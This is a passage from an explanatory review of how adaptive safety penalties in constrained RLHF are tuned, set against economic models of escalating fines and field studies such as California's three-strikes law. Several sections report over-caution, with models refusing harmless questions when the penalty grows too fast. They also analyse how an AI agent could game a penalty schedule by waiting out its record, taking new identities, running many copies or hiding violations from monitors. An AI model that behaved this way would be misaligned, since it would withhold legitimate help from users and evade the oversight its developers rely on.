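The result must stay between zero and a cap. Here λ₁ is the starting value of λ, C is the largest possible cost, K is the number of updates, and the cost limit is zero. No update can move λ by more than λ₁/√K, which is about 0.45 when λ₁ = 2 and K = 20.

Du and colleagues ran a program with much less cautious settings. It updates ln λ at a rate of 0.5, with λ starting at 2 and capped at 10. They built it on the Safe RLHF code. If it includes the same extra factor of λ, a violation of 1 would raise λ from 2 to 5.4 in one update and to the cap in the next. With a violation of 0.1, λ would reach the cap in nine updates.

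The adaptive stage lasted 20 updates and took less than an hour. λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. λ did not swing repeatedly, but this is weak evidence of stability, because a single swing in the two-answer example would take longer than this whole run. The program also averages the cost over 128 answers, which delays λ's response. If each update adds 16 answers, the average covers the last eight updates, or two-fifths of the run.

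Du and colleagues tried four cost limits. In these results, higher scores are better for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Helpfulness was 5.7 points lower with a limit of 1.495 than with a limit of 1.5. The tighter limit would raise λ by only an extra 0.5% per update at λ = 2, or 2.5% at λ = 10, so chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation for a drop that large.

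The four adaptive runs also conflict with the paper's other results. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, a version with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, better than all four adaptive runs on harmlessness and three of them on helpfulness. Yet Du and colleagues report in their main results that the adaptive stage significantly improved a model trained with λ fixed at 2. They don't explain the difference, so the four adaptive runs are weak evidence about how well a growing λ works.

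### Calculating λ before training

Developers may be able to avoid increasing λ during training. Du and colleagues describe two other DPO-based methods that fix λ before the final training. SACPO needs the right value in advance, while PeCAN calculates it from the starting model's answers.

The calculation works because of the KL penalty. For a given λ, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

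e^((reward − λ × cost) / β)

and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Developers can therefore collect answers from the starting model, reweight them for different values of λ, and find the value that would bring the average cost to the limit.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often: a harmful one with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, and a refusal with a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0. With β = 0.1, a λ of 2.72 reduces the harmful answer's share to 10%. With β = 1, λ must be 4.70 to do the same, because the stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour.

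Li and colleagues object that a real network may be unable to match the ideal model. The estimate will also be poor if the ideal model relies on answers that the starting model rarely gives. A calculated λ could still be a good starting point for developers to adjust slowly during training.

### Caps and safety margins

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. They found that ordinary updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they capped it. Their main text gives an additive rule that keeps λ between zero and the cap, while the appendix gives the Safe RLHF rule. They give no values for the growth rate or the cap.

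Early in training, λ quickly reached the cap and stayed there as harmful answers became less common. It then oscillated along with the reward and the cost while the cost was near the limit, and finally fell to zero. The fall to zero fits the additive rule better, since a rule that updates ln λ can't bring λ to zero.

Over-enforcement can outlast the penalty that caused it. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model gives during training, so if a strong penalty has made useful but borderline answers very rare, the model has little chance to relearn them after λ falls. A final λ of zero could therefore mean that the model has learned to be both safe and helpful, or that it is still too cautious.

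Ji and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive penalties from different starting values. With λ fixed, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values could produce gibberish. With an adaptive λ, win rates against the original model stayed at about 70% for both helpfulness and safety. The starting value may have mattered little because λ reached the cap so early, in which case the level of the cap may have mattered more.

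Developers can use Du and colleagues' theory to estimate a cap on λ from a model that refuses harmful questions. The right λ is at most the reward lost by using that model instead of the best permitted one, divided by how far the refusing model's cost is below the limit. If refusing loses 3 points of reward and puts the cost 2 points below the limit, λ never needs to exceed 1.5. Developers don't know the best permitted reward in advance, but an upper estimate still gives a valid cap. In their own experiment, Du and colleagues treated the cap as a setting to tune.

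Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin to the limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K depends on the number of answers and the desired confidence level. λ then penalises any excess over the limit, including the margin. With their settings, K is about 1 for a batch of 32 answers and about 0.5 for a batch of 128. Training therefore deliberately over-enforces the limit by aiming for an average cost well below it. After training, they test the model on 4,000 separate prompts and accept it only if they can be 90% confident that its average cost is within the limit.

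In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just below the target of 10%. In single trials at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF can be expected to miss sometimes because it steers the average cost towards the limit itself, so a small error can put the cost over the limit.

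The margin did not appear to make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's answers in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. However, Chittepu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, so the margin may not be the only reason for the improvement.

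Their guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not harm as people would judge it. They also trained the cost model only on rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a cost limit of zero is harder to interpret in their experiments.

### What the growth rates have in common

The five experiments differ in almost everything that affects the choice of growth rate.

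| Work | How λ updates | Growth rate | Cap | Reported behaviour of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | log step with an extra factor of λ | 0.01, then 0.04 | none given | smaller once within the limit |
| Li and colleagues | log step with prediction | 0.5 | none given | ordinary updates unstable |
| Du and colleagues | log step | 0.5 | 10 | one rise and one fall |
| Ji and colleagues | additive in the text, log step in the appendix | not given | yes, value not given | reaches the cap, oscillates, falls to zero |
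| Chittepu and colleagues | follows Safe RLHF, with a margin | Safe RLHF's settings | none given | not reported |

None of these papers tests several growth rates on a language model while holding everything else fixed. The closest comparison is between the first round of Safe RLHF and the experiment by Li and colleagues, which used the same cost model. A rate of 0.01 worked in Safe RLHF, and ordinary updates failed at 0.5 in Li and colleagues' experiment. The rate at which ordinary updates start to fail may lie between these values, but the language model also learned faster in the second experiment, so growth in λ may not be the only cause of the failure.

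The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. Developers who borrowed a growth rate would also have to adjust it to the scale of their own cost model's scores, as they would for the scale of rewards in robot tasks.

The amount of training data for the cost model also matters. With 5,000 comparisons, Ji and colleagues' cost model picked the safer answer only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With 10,000 it reached 76.6%, and with 30,000 it reached 80.4%. Their reward model reached 82.2% with only 5,000. Developers could therefore have a good measure of helpfulness long before they have a good measure of harm. Raising λ at that stage, whether quickly or slowly, would mostly amplify the cost model's errors.

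### Refusal as over-enforcement

A robot that avoids every hazard by standing still usually earns little reward, but a language model can refuse some questions and still earn reward on the rest. It can also use nearly the same words for every refusal, which is probably easier to learn than a safe and useful answer to each question. Refusing harmless questions is therefore a likely form of over-enforcement when λ grows too fast.

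A model that refused ordinary medical questions as well as dangerous ones could still do well on a test made up mainly of dangerous questions. Du and colleagues found that models with higher harmlessness ratings from GPT-4 also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. They suggest that GPT-4 may rate safer models as more helpful when the questions are sensitive.

The main results of the five papers don't include how often the models refuse harmless questions. Safe RLHF provides some evidence against widespread refusal. Human judges rated its third-round model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness than the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. But the model could still be too cautious on kinds of questions that the test didn't include.

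A limit on the average cost can encourage needless caution. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but limited the average instead because the stricter rule was too hard to enforce. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful, with a cost of 5 each, and the other 90 are harmless, with a cost of −0.5 each. The average is 0.05, slightly above a limit of zero. If the model makes the harmless answers more cautious and their cost falls to −1 each, the average drops to −0.4. The model now meets the limit and λ starts to fall, even though all 10 harmful answers remain. Answers that fool the cost model could produce a similar result.

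Developers can make this less likely by changing how they score refusals. Ji and colleagues rate safety from −3 to 3, giving a bare refusal 0 and the highest scores to answers that explain the danger in detail. If the cost model learns this distinction, a growing λ should favour a useful explanation over a bare refusal. Developers would still need to test the model on harmless questions during training, because a falling average cost doesn't show whether the model is giving fewer harmful answers or refusing more harmless questions.

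## Economic models of offenders who know the penalty schedule

The systems in the training experiments could not anticipate penalties. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which offenders know the penalty for each further offence and plan around it. Their models give different answers on whether a second offence should carry a larger penalty than the first, mostly because they make different assumptions about what offenders can do and what resources enforcers have.

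### Why rising fines are a puzzle

Most of this work builds on an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In Becker's framework, people break a rule if they gain more from it than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard result:

best fine = harm ÷ probability of detection

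If an offence does $1,000 of harm and enforcers catch one offender in four, the best fine is $4,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, so people offend only when they gain more than the harm they cause.

The penalty formula does not include the offender's record. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, points out that dumping waste in the ocean does the same damage whether it is a company's first offence or its tenth. Miceli (2012) notes in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* that this view treats repeat crimes like repeat purchases, where a customer doesn't pay more for a second loaf of bread than for the first.

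The formula counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. AI developers who forbid something usually want it never to happen, however much the system would gain. But that aim doesn't justify a rising schedule either. If the first fine is higher than anyone's gain, no rational person commits a first offence, so there are no second offences to punish. Yet legal systems nearly everywhere punish repeat offenders more severely. Dana cites an American workplace safety law that allows up to ten times the base penalty for a repeat violation.

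### A two-period model in which fines should fall

Emons (2001) goes further in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finding that the second fine should be lower than the first. In his model, an agent lives for two periods and can break the rule once in each, gaining b each time. The enforcer catches each offence with probability p and charges s₁ for a first conviction and s₂ for a second. The enforcer cannot take more than the agent's wealth W, so s₁ + s₂ = W. Catching offenders is expensive, so the enforcer wants the lowest p that prevents every offence.

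Let b = 10 and W = 60. The agent has several plans to choose from, with these expected profits:

- Offend once, in either period: 10 − p·s₁
- Offend in both periods: 20 − p·s₁ − p[(1 − p)s₁ + p·s₂]
- Offend, then offend again only if not caught: (10 − p·s₁) + (1 − p)(10 − p·s₁)
- Offend, then offend again only if caught: (10 − p·s₁) + p(10 − p·s₂)

To prevent all offences, the enforcer has to make sure that none of these plans is profitable. The table shows the lowest p that does so for each of three schedules, and what each plan would then earn.

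| | Fines of 20, then 40 | Fines of 30, then 30 | Fines of 60, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection needed | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Offend once | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Offend in both periods | −5 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Again only if not caught | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Again only if caught | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rising schedule, a fine of 20 deters the first offence only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. The 40 reserved for a second conviction doesn't help deter the first offence, because the agent can avoid it by stopping after the first conviction. Moving that money to the first fine lets the enforcer catch fewer offenders without encouraging more offences.

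The best schedule in this model takes everything for the first offence and nothing for the second. An agent has to lose 60 before it can offend for free. The first offence gains 10 and costs 12 on average, and a one-in-five chance of gaining another 10 adds 2, so the plan breaks even. In general, setting this plan's profit to zero gives p = b/(W − b).

Once a second offence has happened, an enforcer might not want to let it go unpunished. Emons examines this problem in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* and finds that a government would keep to a falling schedule if the gain and the harm are not too large. Otherwise, equal fines are best. Falling fines also have some experimental support. Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues tested a similar model in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* and found that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones.

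The result depends on both fines coming out of the same total of 60. If the enforcer could take 60 in each period, it could charge the maximum both times without lowering one fine to raise the other.

### Models in which rising fines can be best

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) show in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that the prospect of a record can deter people from committing a first offence, because they consider how a conviction would affect their next fine.

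Suppose the largest possible fine is 16, the chance of detection is 50%, and a person gains 9 from each offence. The expected fine is 8, so the person offends in both periods. Now suppose the enforcer charges only 10 in the second period to anyone without a record. A person who waits earns 9 − 5 = 4 in the second period. A person who offends in both periods earns 1 in the first, then either 1 or 4 with equal chances, for an expected total of 3.5. Waiting is better, so the discount prevents the first offence. However, people who gain between 5 and 8, who would otherwise never have offended, now offend in the second period. Miceli points out that fines don't rise for any individual in this model, because a person convicted twice pays the maximum both times.

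Accidents can also be a reason for fines to rise. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, assumes that even honest people sometimes break the rule by mistake. He finds that fines should fall with each offence if the gain from offending is small and rise if it is large. Rising fines make honesty more attractive because an honest person with an occasional accident mostly pays the low first fine, while a deliberate offender soon reaches the higher ones. But Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, objects that this model makes people choose permanently between always offending deliberately and never doing so. In the two-period example above, agents can change their plans after a conviction, and a rising schedule is the most expensive of the three to enforce.

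In Miceli's own model, enforcers don't know how much offenders gain, punishment is costly, and some people will offend whatever the fine. Suppose the enforcer catches every offence, each offence does 20 of harm, and each unit of punishment costs society 1. One tenth of offenders gain 8, another tenth gain 10, and the remaining 80% can't be deterred.

Suppose the enforcer sets no penalty for the first offence and a penalty of 10 for the second. Everybody then offends once, doing 20 of harm per person, and only the undeterrable 80% offend again, each adding 20 of harm and 10 of punishment. The total is 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 per person. If the penalty is instead 20 for the first offence and nothing for the second, only the undeterrable people offend, but each does 40 of harm over two offences and receives 20 of punishment, for a total of 0.8 × 60 = 48. The rising schedule has the lower total because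 it imposes less punishment on people it cannot deter. If only half of the people were undeterrable, the totals would be 35 for the rising schedule and 30 for the falling one. With these figures, the two schedules have equal totals when two thirds are undeterrable.

Endres and Rundshagen (2016) derive the fastest-growing schedule in *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders*. When nobody knows which period will be their last, the cheapest way to hold offences at a given level is to impose no penalty up to a certain number of convictions and the maximum from then on, with at most one intermediate step. When people live for exactly two periods, either a rising or a falling schedule can be cheapest.

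The savings from perfecting the schedule may be small. In one example, Endres and Rundshagen replace fines of 1, 2 and then 10 with fines of 0, about 3.2 and then 10. The number of offences stays the same, and the cost of punishment falls by about 1%. The model also assumes that records never expire and that offenders can't get rid of them. This matters a great deal for a schedule that starts at zero.

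### Whether offenders or enforcers learn faster

The formula for the best fine does allow fines to change with the offender's record if the chance of detection changes too. Mungan argues that offenders learn from experience how to avoid detection. Suppose an offence does 100 of harm and enforcers catch 50% of first-time offenders. Those who got away with a first offence have learned something, so enforcers catch 40% of them the next time. Those who were convicted have learned even more, so enforcers catch 30% of them.

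The enforcer can't distinguish a first-time offender from someone who has offended before without being caught, so both pay the same fine. In Mungan's model, fines of 214 for people without a record and 333 for people with a record lead everyone to offend only if they gain more than the harm they cause. The fine is higher for people with a record because convicted offenders have become harder to catch.

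But enforcers also learn. If what they learn about convicted offenders raises the chance of catching them from 30% to 55%, the second fine should be 182, lower than the first. The second fine falls below the first once that chance exceeds about 47%. Mungan expects offenders to learn faster than enforcers when the offences are minor, such as speeding or travelling without a ticket, because studying individual offenders would not be worth the enforcers' time.

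Dana thinks repeat offenders are often easier to catch. Police start with known burglars, whose fingerprints are on file, and inspectors tend to audit companies that have broken the rules before. In one example, a violation does $200 of harm and a first conviction raises the chance of detection from 20% to 30%, so the best fine falls from $1,000 to about $667. Dana considers this argument strongest for regulatory offences, which often go unnoticed without an inspection, and weakest for crimes such as assault.

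Psychology may strengthen the case for falling fines. Dana suggests that people underestimate the risk of being caught until it happens, and that a recent punishment then makes them overestimate it. But a first conviction damages a reputation more than a fourth does, so a rising legal fine could offset the falling social penalty and leave the total about the same.

### Rising fines that begin as a discount

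Fines can also rise with repeat offenses because the enforcer cannot commit to future fines. Buehler and Eschenbaum (2020), in *Explaining escalating prices and fines*, treat a fine as a price and compare repeat offenders to returning customers. In their simplest example, which has two periods, the enforcer catches everyone and cares only about revenue. If offenders' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and both sides value next period's money at 90% of today's, an enforcer who can commit to future fines maximizes revenue by charging everyone 50 in both periods.

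Without that commitment, the enforcer will want to collect something in the second period from people who didn't offend in the first, so it lowers the fine for anyone with a clean record. People expect this, and some of them wait. The enforcer charges 33 in the first period and, in the second, 30 for a first offence and 59 for a repeat offence. Somebody who gains 50 from an offence could make about 17 by offending in the first period, but waiting for the lower fine is worth about 18.

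The higher fine for repeat offenders prevents no repeat offences here, because only people who gain at least 59 offend in the first period, and all of them are willing to pay 59 to offend again. Buehler and Eschenbaum find that the fine no longer rises for repeat offenders if the enforcer can commit to future fines, or if it gives full weight to offenders' gains. A rising schedule is therefore not, by itself, evidence of better deterrence.

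### Waiting for the record to clear

Many rising schedules erase old offences from the record. Suppose an agent gains 10 from each violation and the enforcer always catches it. The fines are 5, 10, 20 and 40, and four periods without a violation clear the record. The agent can violate the rule once, pay 5, comply for four periods and start again. It makes a net gain of 5 in every five-period cycle for as long as the schedule lasts.

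Even if the enforcer raised the later fines to 1,000,000, the agent would still earn 5 per cycle with this plan because it never pays more than the first fine. A flat fine of 12 would deter the agent, since it would then lose 2 on every violation.

A schedule is exploitable when the agent can adapt to the penalty rule and keep breaking the underlying one. Making the record take longer to clear would make violations less frequent but wouldn't end them. If clearing it took 49 clean periods, the agent would earn 5 every 50 periods, whereas with a permanent record it could earn 5 only once.

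Imperfect detection makes the cycle more profitable. If the enforcer catches half of all violations, the agent can break the rule in every period until it is caught, then comply for four. On average, it commits two violations per cycle, gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15 every six periods. A flat fine would now have to exceed 20 to deter violations.

A flat fine has a weakness too, because the enforcer has to know how much the agent gains. If each violation gains 15 instead of 10 and detection is certain, an agent facing a flat fine of 12 profits by 3 each time and violates the rule in every period. Under the rising schedule, its best plan is to violate twice and then behave for four periods, so it breaks the rule in a third of all periods. If fines start at 12 and double, its best plan is to violate once every five periods. That schedule stops the agent completely if the gain is 10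 and limits the violations if the enforcer has underestimated the gain. In these examples, the first fine determines whether occasional violations are profitable, and the growth rate determines how many the agent commits before it stops to clear its record.

### New identities and multiple copies

An agent that can take a new identity doesn't have to wait for its record to clear. If a new identity costs 1, the agent can violate the rule, pay the fine of 5, switch identities and repeat this in the next period. It earns 4 per period this way, compared with an average of 1 if it waits. If a new identity costs more than 4, waiting is more profitable. The agent therefore never has to pay more for a violation than the first fine plus the cost of a new identity, even if the schedule sets higher fines for repeat violations.

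A flat fine of 12 works just as well against an agent that changes identity, if the agent must pay before it leaves. If switching also lets it escape the current fine, no schedule of fines can stop it. The enforcer would need to collect a deposit in advance and keep it if the agent broke the rule.

AI agents may not even need to switch. An operator could run 1,000 copies of an agent under separate accounts and let each violate the rule once. With a first fine of 5, they would earn a total of 5,000 without any account reaching the second step. To prevent this, the enforcer could keep one record for the operator or for all copies of the same model. But pooling records causes problems when the enforcer makes mistakes.

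### When the penalty cannot get any worse

Penalties also affect which offence people choose. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the law gives the kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. Economists call the incentive to choose a less harmful offence *marginal deterrence*.

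A penalty schedule that rises towards a cap gradually removes the incentive to choose a smaller violation over a larger one. Suppose a small violation gains the agent 10 and has a first fine of 12, while a large one gains 70 and has a first fine of 80. Both fines double with each past offence, up to a cap of 100. If an agent with a clean record chooses the large violation over the small one, it gains 60 more but is fined 68 more. After three offences, the fines are 96 and 100. The agent now has a strong reason to obey the rule, but if something makes it break the rule anyway, the large violation still gains it 60 more and adds only 4 to the fine.

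One way to discourage offenders from committing worse violations is to keep fines for small ones well below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, analyse a case in which the more harmful act already carries the largest possible fine and still isn't fully deterred. The expected fine for the lesser act should then be lower than the harm it does, so that people who are going to offend have a reason to choose it. The drawback is that more people commit the lesser offence. Enforcers can also put more effort into detecting the worse act, which increases its expected fine without raising the maximum.

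Emons's falling schedule has the same problem in an extreme form. Once the enforcer has taken all 60, the agent has no financial reason to avoid a second offence of any size. That doesn't matter in the model, because the schedule prevents every first offence and there is only one kind of offence to commit. It could matter a lot if the enforcer underestimated the agent's gain.

### Mistaken penalties

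Mistakes weaken deterrence whether the enforcer lets guilty people off or punishes innocent ones. Suppose the enforcer investigates half of all people, the fine is 100, and an investigation reaches the wrong result 10% of the time. A guilty person expects to pay 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 and an innocent person 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. Breaking the rule therefore adds only 40 to the expected fine, compared with 50 if investigations were perfect. Polinsky and Shavell show that a higher fine can make up the difference, but innocent people will also pay more.

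A rising schedule compounds these errors, because a mistaken finding also raises every later fine. Suppose an honest agent has a probability ε of being wrongly penalised in each period, and each finding multiplies the next fine by g. If the record is permanent, then after n periods the agent's next fine will on average be

first fine × (1 + (g − 1)ε)ⁿ

The table compares the average total that an honest agent pays over 100 periods under a flat fine of 12 and under fines that start at 5 and double without a cap.

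| Chance of a false finding per period | Flat fine of 12 | Doubling from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 9 |
| 5% | 60 | 653 |
| 10% | 120 | about 68,900 |

When mistakes are very rare, agents pay slightly less on average under the doubling schedule than under the flat fine. But raising the error rate from 5% to 10% only doubles the average cost of the flat fine, while it multiplies the average cost of the doubling schedule by about 100. A few agents with unusually many false findings account for much of the doubling schedule's averages. At a 5% error rate, an agent with the expected five false findings would pay 155 under that schedule.

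Wiping the record after four clean periods protects honest agents well. With a 5% error rate, a wrongly penalised agent has an 81% chance of getting through the next four periods without another false finding. But dishonest agents can also behave for four periods to clear their record, then offend again. Pooling the records of many copies makes false findings accumulate faster. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of a false finding per period, the shared record gains about one per period, so a fine that doubles with each finding would double about once per period for every copy.

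Some economists have argued that the risk of wrongful conviction is a reason for fines to rise. Emons summarises a model by Chu, Hu and Huang in which the enforcer lowers the first fine and slightly raises the second, leaving deterrence unchanged. Since the same innocent person is rarely convicted twice, the total cost of wrongful convictions falls. If errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, for example, only one innocent person in 400 would be convicted twice in two periods. The argument supports a gentle rise and depends on errors being independent, or nearly so. But a program that wrongly flags a harmless action as a violation is likely to flag it every time the agent repeats it. A second finding would then add almost no evidence of guilt, yet it would raise the fine.

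The risk of a mistaken penalty can also make people too careful. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when enforcers measure precautions imperfectly, people often do more than the rule requires so that an error won't put them below the standard. An escalating penalty schedule could have a similar effect on an AI agent. If the agent expected a false finding to raise all its future penalties, it might refuse harmless tasks that looked similar to forbidden ones.

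### Which assumptions fit an AI agent that reads its rules

All these models assume that a penalty takes away something the offender wants and that the offender thinks ahead. An AI agent could meet both conditions if, for example, it were told in its instructions that it would lose computing credits it needed for later tasks whenever it broke a rule. But an agent might also obey only because it was trained to follow instructions, and then the steepness of the schedule might hardly matter. Developers could check by varying the later fines while keeping the rule and the first fine the same. If the agent's behaviour didn't change, these models would be of little use for understanding it.

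Emons's limit on total fines fits an agent with a fixed budget of credits or permissions. It suggests taking a substantial part of that budget for the first offence instead of reserving most of it for penalties on later ones. Marginal deterrence is a reason not to take the whole budget at once, because no further fine would then be available to deter another or a worse offence.

Miceli's undeterrable offenders resemble a system that can't yet follow the rule, or one that has misunderstood it. Raising the penalty for either system would only take away resources it could use for permitted work. A light first penalty followed by an investigation makes sense if such cases are common. The model gives less support to a light first penalty when most violations are deliberate and even one would do serious harm.

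Dana's argument about learning seems to fit AI agents better than Mungan's, at least when developers keep good records. After a violation, developers can examine the agent's logs and start checking all its later actions, often with little effort. What they learn may also help them catch other copies of the same model. A frozen model can't learn from its own convictions unless it stores lessons between tasks. A system that learns to hide violations during training would strengthen Mungan's case.

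Buehler and Eschenbaum's explanation hardly applies, because developers don't usually earn revenue from an agent's fines. Developers can also commit to a schedule more easily than a government can, by having a program apply it automatically. Committing to monitoring is harder, since checking an agent that has behaved well for months can look like a waste of money. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) concludes that severe penalties deter only if the enforcer is committed to gathering information. An agent that learned its developers had stopped checking would have no reason to fear any penalty on the schedule.

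## Field studies of escalating sanctions on people and firms

People who face the harshest penalties in a schedule have already broken the rule several times, so they are more likely than others to break it again. If researchers compared them with first-time offenders, harsh penalties would seem to cause crime. To avoid this, researchers compare people with similar records who face different next penalties, or study a change in the schedule that affects some people and not others.

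### California's three-strikes law

In 1994 California adopted an unusually steep schedule. A conviction for a serious or violent felony counts as a strike. One strike doubles the sentence for any later felony. Two strikes triple it or raise it to 25 years to life, whichever is longer. (In 2012 voters ended the 25-to-life term for non-violent felonies.) Offenders with a strike must also serve 80% of the sentence before parole, rather than the more usual 50%. For a felony that normally carries three years, time in prison would rise from 1.5 years with no strikes to 4.8 years with one and 20 years with two.

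Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated the effect of the last step in California's escalating sentences. They followed people released from the state's prisons in 1994 who had been tried twice for offences that could count as strikes. In this group, 974 people had two strikes and faced 25 years to life for any new felony. Another 473 had only one strike, because one of their trials ended in a conviction for a lesser offence, and they faced a doubled sentence.

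The group with two strikes had an arrest rate about 15% lower. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the third strike quadrupled the time served, from a little over 5 years to 22. Arrests therefore fell by only about 1.2% for each 10% added to the sentence.

The comparison works only if chance decided who got the second strike. Helland and Tabarrok checked this by looking at groups with the same kinds of record in other states. The groups had similar arrest rates in Illinois and New York, which had no such law, but different rates in Texas, which had one. In California, however, people with two strikes already had fewer arrests than the comparison group (an average of 7.6, compared with 8.5), including fewer for drugs. The later gap was also mostly in drug arrests, which were 31% lower for people with two strikes. For the serious crimes in the FBI's main statistics, the difference was 0.3%,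 with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The last step may therefore have deterred less crime than the 15% suggests.

*I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) studied which crimes people committed if they still offended under California's three-strikes law. On a third strike, a theft can carry the same sentence as a robbery, which removes much of the incentive to choose the lesser crime. Iyengar used arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego to compare people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, before and after the law. The chance of reoffending within two years fell by 18% for people facing a second strike and 28% for people facing a third. Among those facing a third strike who reoffended, the share of crimes that were violent rose by about 9 percentage points.

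Violent crime can fall even as its share of all crime rises. Suppose 30 of 100 offences would have been violent. If total offences fall by 28% to 72, and 39% of those are violent, there are 28 violent offences. Iyengar estimates that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by keeping people out of crime and added 21,000 by making offenders switch to worse offences. Iyengar also acknowledges that there may have been less switching, because violent offenders may be harder to deter than thieves. One piece of evidence for switching is that people without a strike became 12% less likely to choose an offence that would give them one.

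A more serious problem with the comparison is that Iyengar assumes any felony after a first strike counts as another strike. Under that assumption, a burglary followed by a theft makes two strikes, while a theft followed by a burglary makes one. But the statute counts only serious or violent felonies as previous strikes, so both people have one strike and face the same doubled sentence. Some of the people in Iyengar's third-strike group were therefore not facing a third strike. This makes the study weak evidence for both the fall in reoffending and the shift towards violence. It is also weak evidence that more repeat offenders committed their next crime outside California, although that would be a natural way to escape a schedule that applies only within the state.

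A mass release in Italy makes it easier to isolate how people respond to the size of the next penalty. In August 2006 the government freed about 22,000 prisoners by suspending up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed a new crime within five years and received more than two years for it would also have to serve the suspended part. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore have very different amounts of time added to a new sentence, depending on how much they had left to serve when they were released.

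Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from an average of about 11.5%. An extra year would lower it by about a sixth. If this is all deterrence, a 10% longer sentence reduces reoffending by about 7%, six times the response in California. However, people with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison, which could have made them less likely to reoffend. The threat was also unusually clear because each person knew how many suspended months they faced, whereas a change in the general law is easier to overlook.

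### Penalty points for drivers

Points systems typically do little at first and then impose a large penalty at a threshold. In Norway, according to *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations*, speeding and various other offences add two or three points, and drivers who reach eight points within three years are disqualified for six months. A driver who collects two points at a time pays only the ordinary fines for the first three offences but is disqualified after the fourth. The Government of Ontario's *Understanding demerit points* lists a warning letter at 6 points, a second letter at 9 and a 30-day suspension at 15. Both schedules resemble the lowest-cost one in Endres and Rundshagen's model.

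TØI, a Norwegian transport research institute, found that drivers close to losing their licence became less likely to commit further violations, even though drivers with many points are probably worse drivers and would be expected to offend more. This suggests deterrence, but part of the fall could be because some drivers had a run of bad luck and then returned to their usual rate of violations. They might also drive less, which would reduce their violations without making them more careful.

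In Denmark, researchers could follow the same drivers before and after the introduction of points. Abay (2018), in *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving*, found that drivers responded to each point, and more strongly as points accumulated. But Abay and Kahsay (2018), in *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies*, found that the effect faded after the first two years following the reform. Danish points lapse after three years, so the effect began to fade before any points could have expired.

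*How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports on a meta-analysis of 24 studies. Crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15% to 20% after countries introduced demerit points, but the decrease was no longer evident after a year and a half. A likely cause is that drivers learned how rarely the police catch anyone. SWOV expects only a short-lived effect where the chance of detection is small or falling. In Britain, deaths and serious injuries dropped after a drink-driving law took effect in 1967, especially on weekend nights, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. In 1970 the police there were giving only one breath test for every two million miles driven.

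The main problem with these before-and-after comparisons is that governments tend to introduce points with a lot of publicity, and sometimes more policing, which could partly explain the early fall in crashes.

The expiry of points should make drivers less careful again. In Norway, someone with six points who waits for the oldest two to lapse can commit another two-point offence without losing their licence. This effect is hard to measure because drivers whose points lapse have kept their licence in the meantime, and they are probably safer than average. Data from Quebec do support the related prediction that drivers become more careful as they accumulate points.

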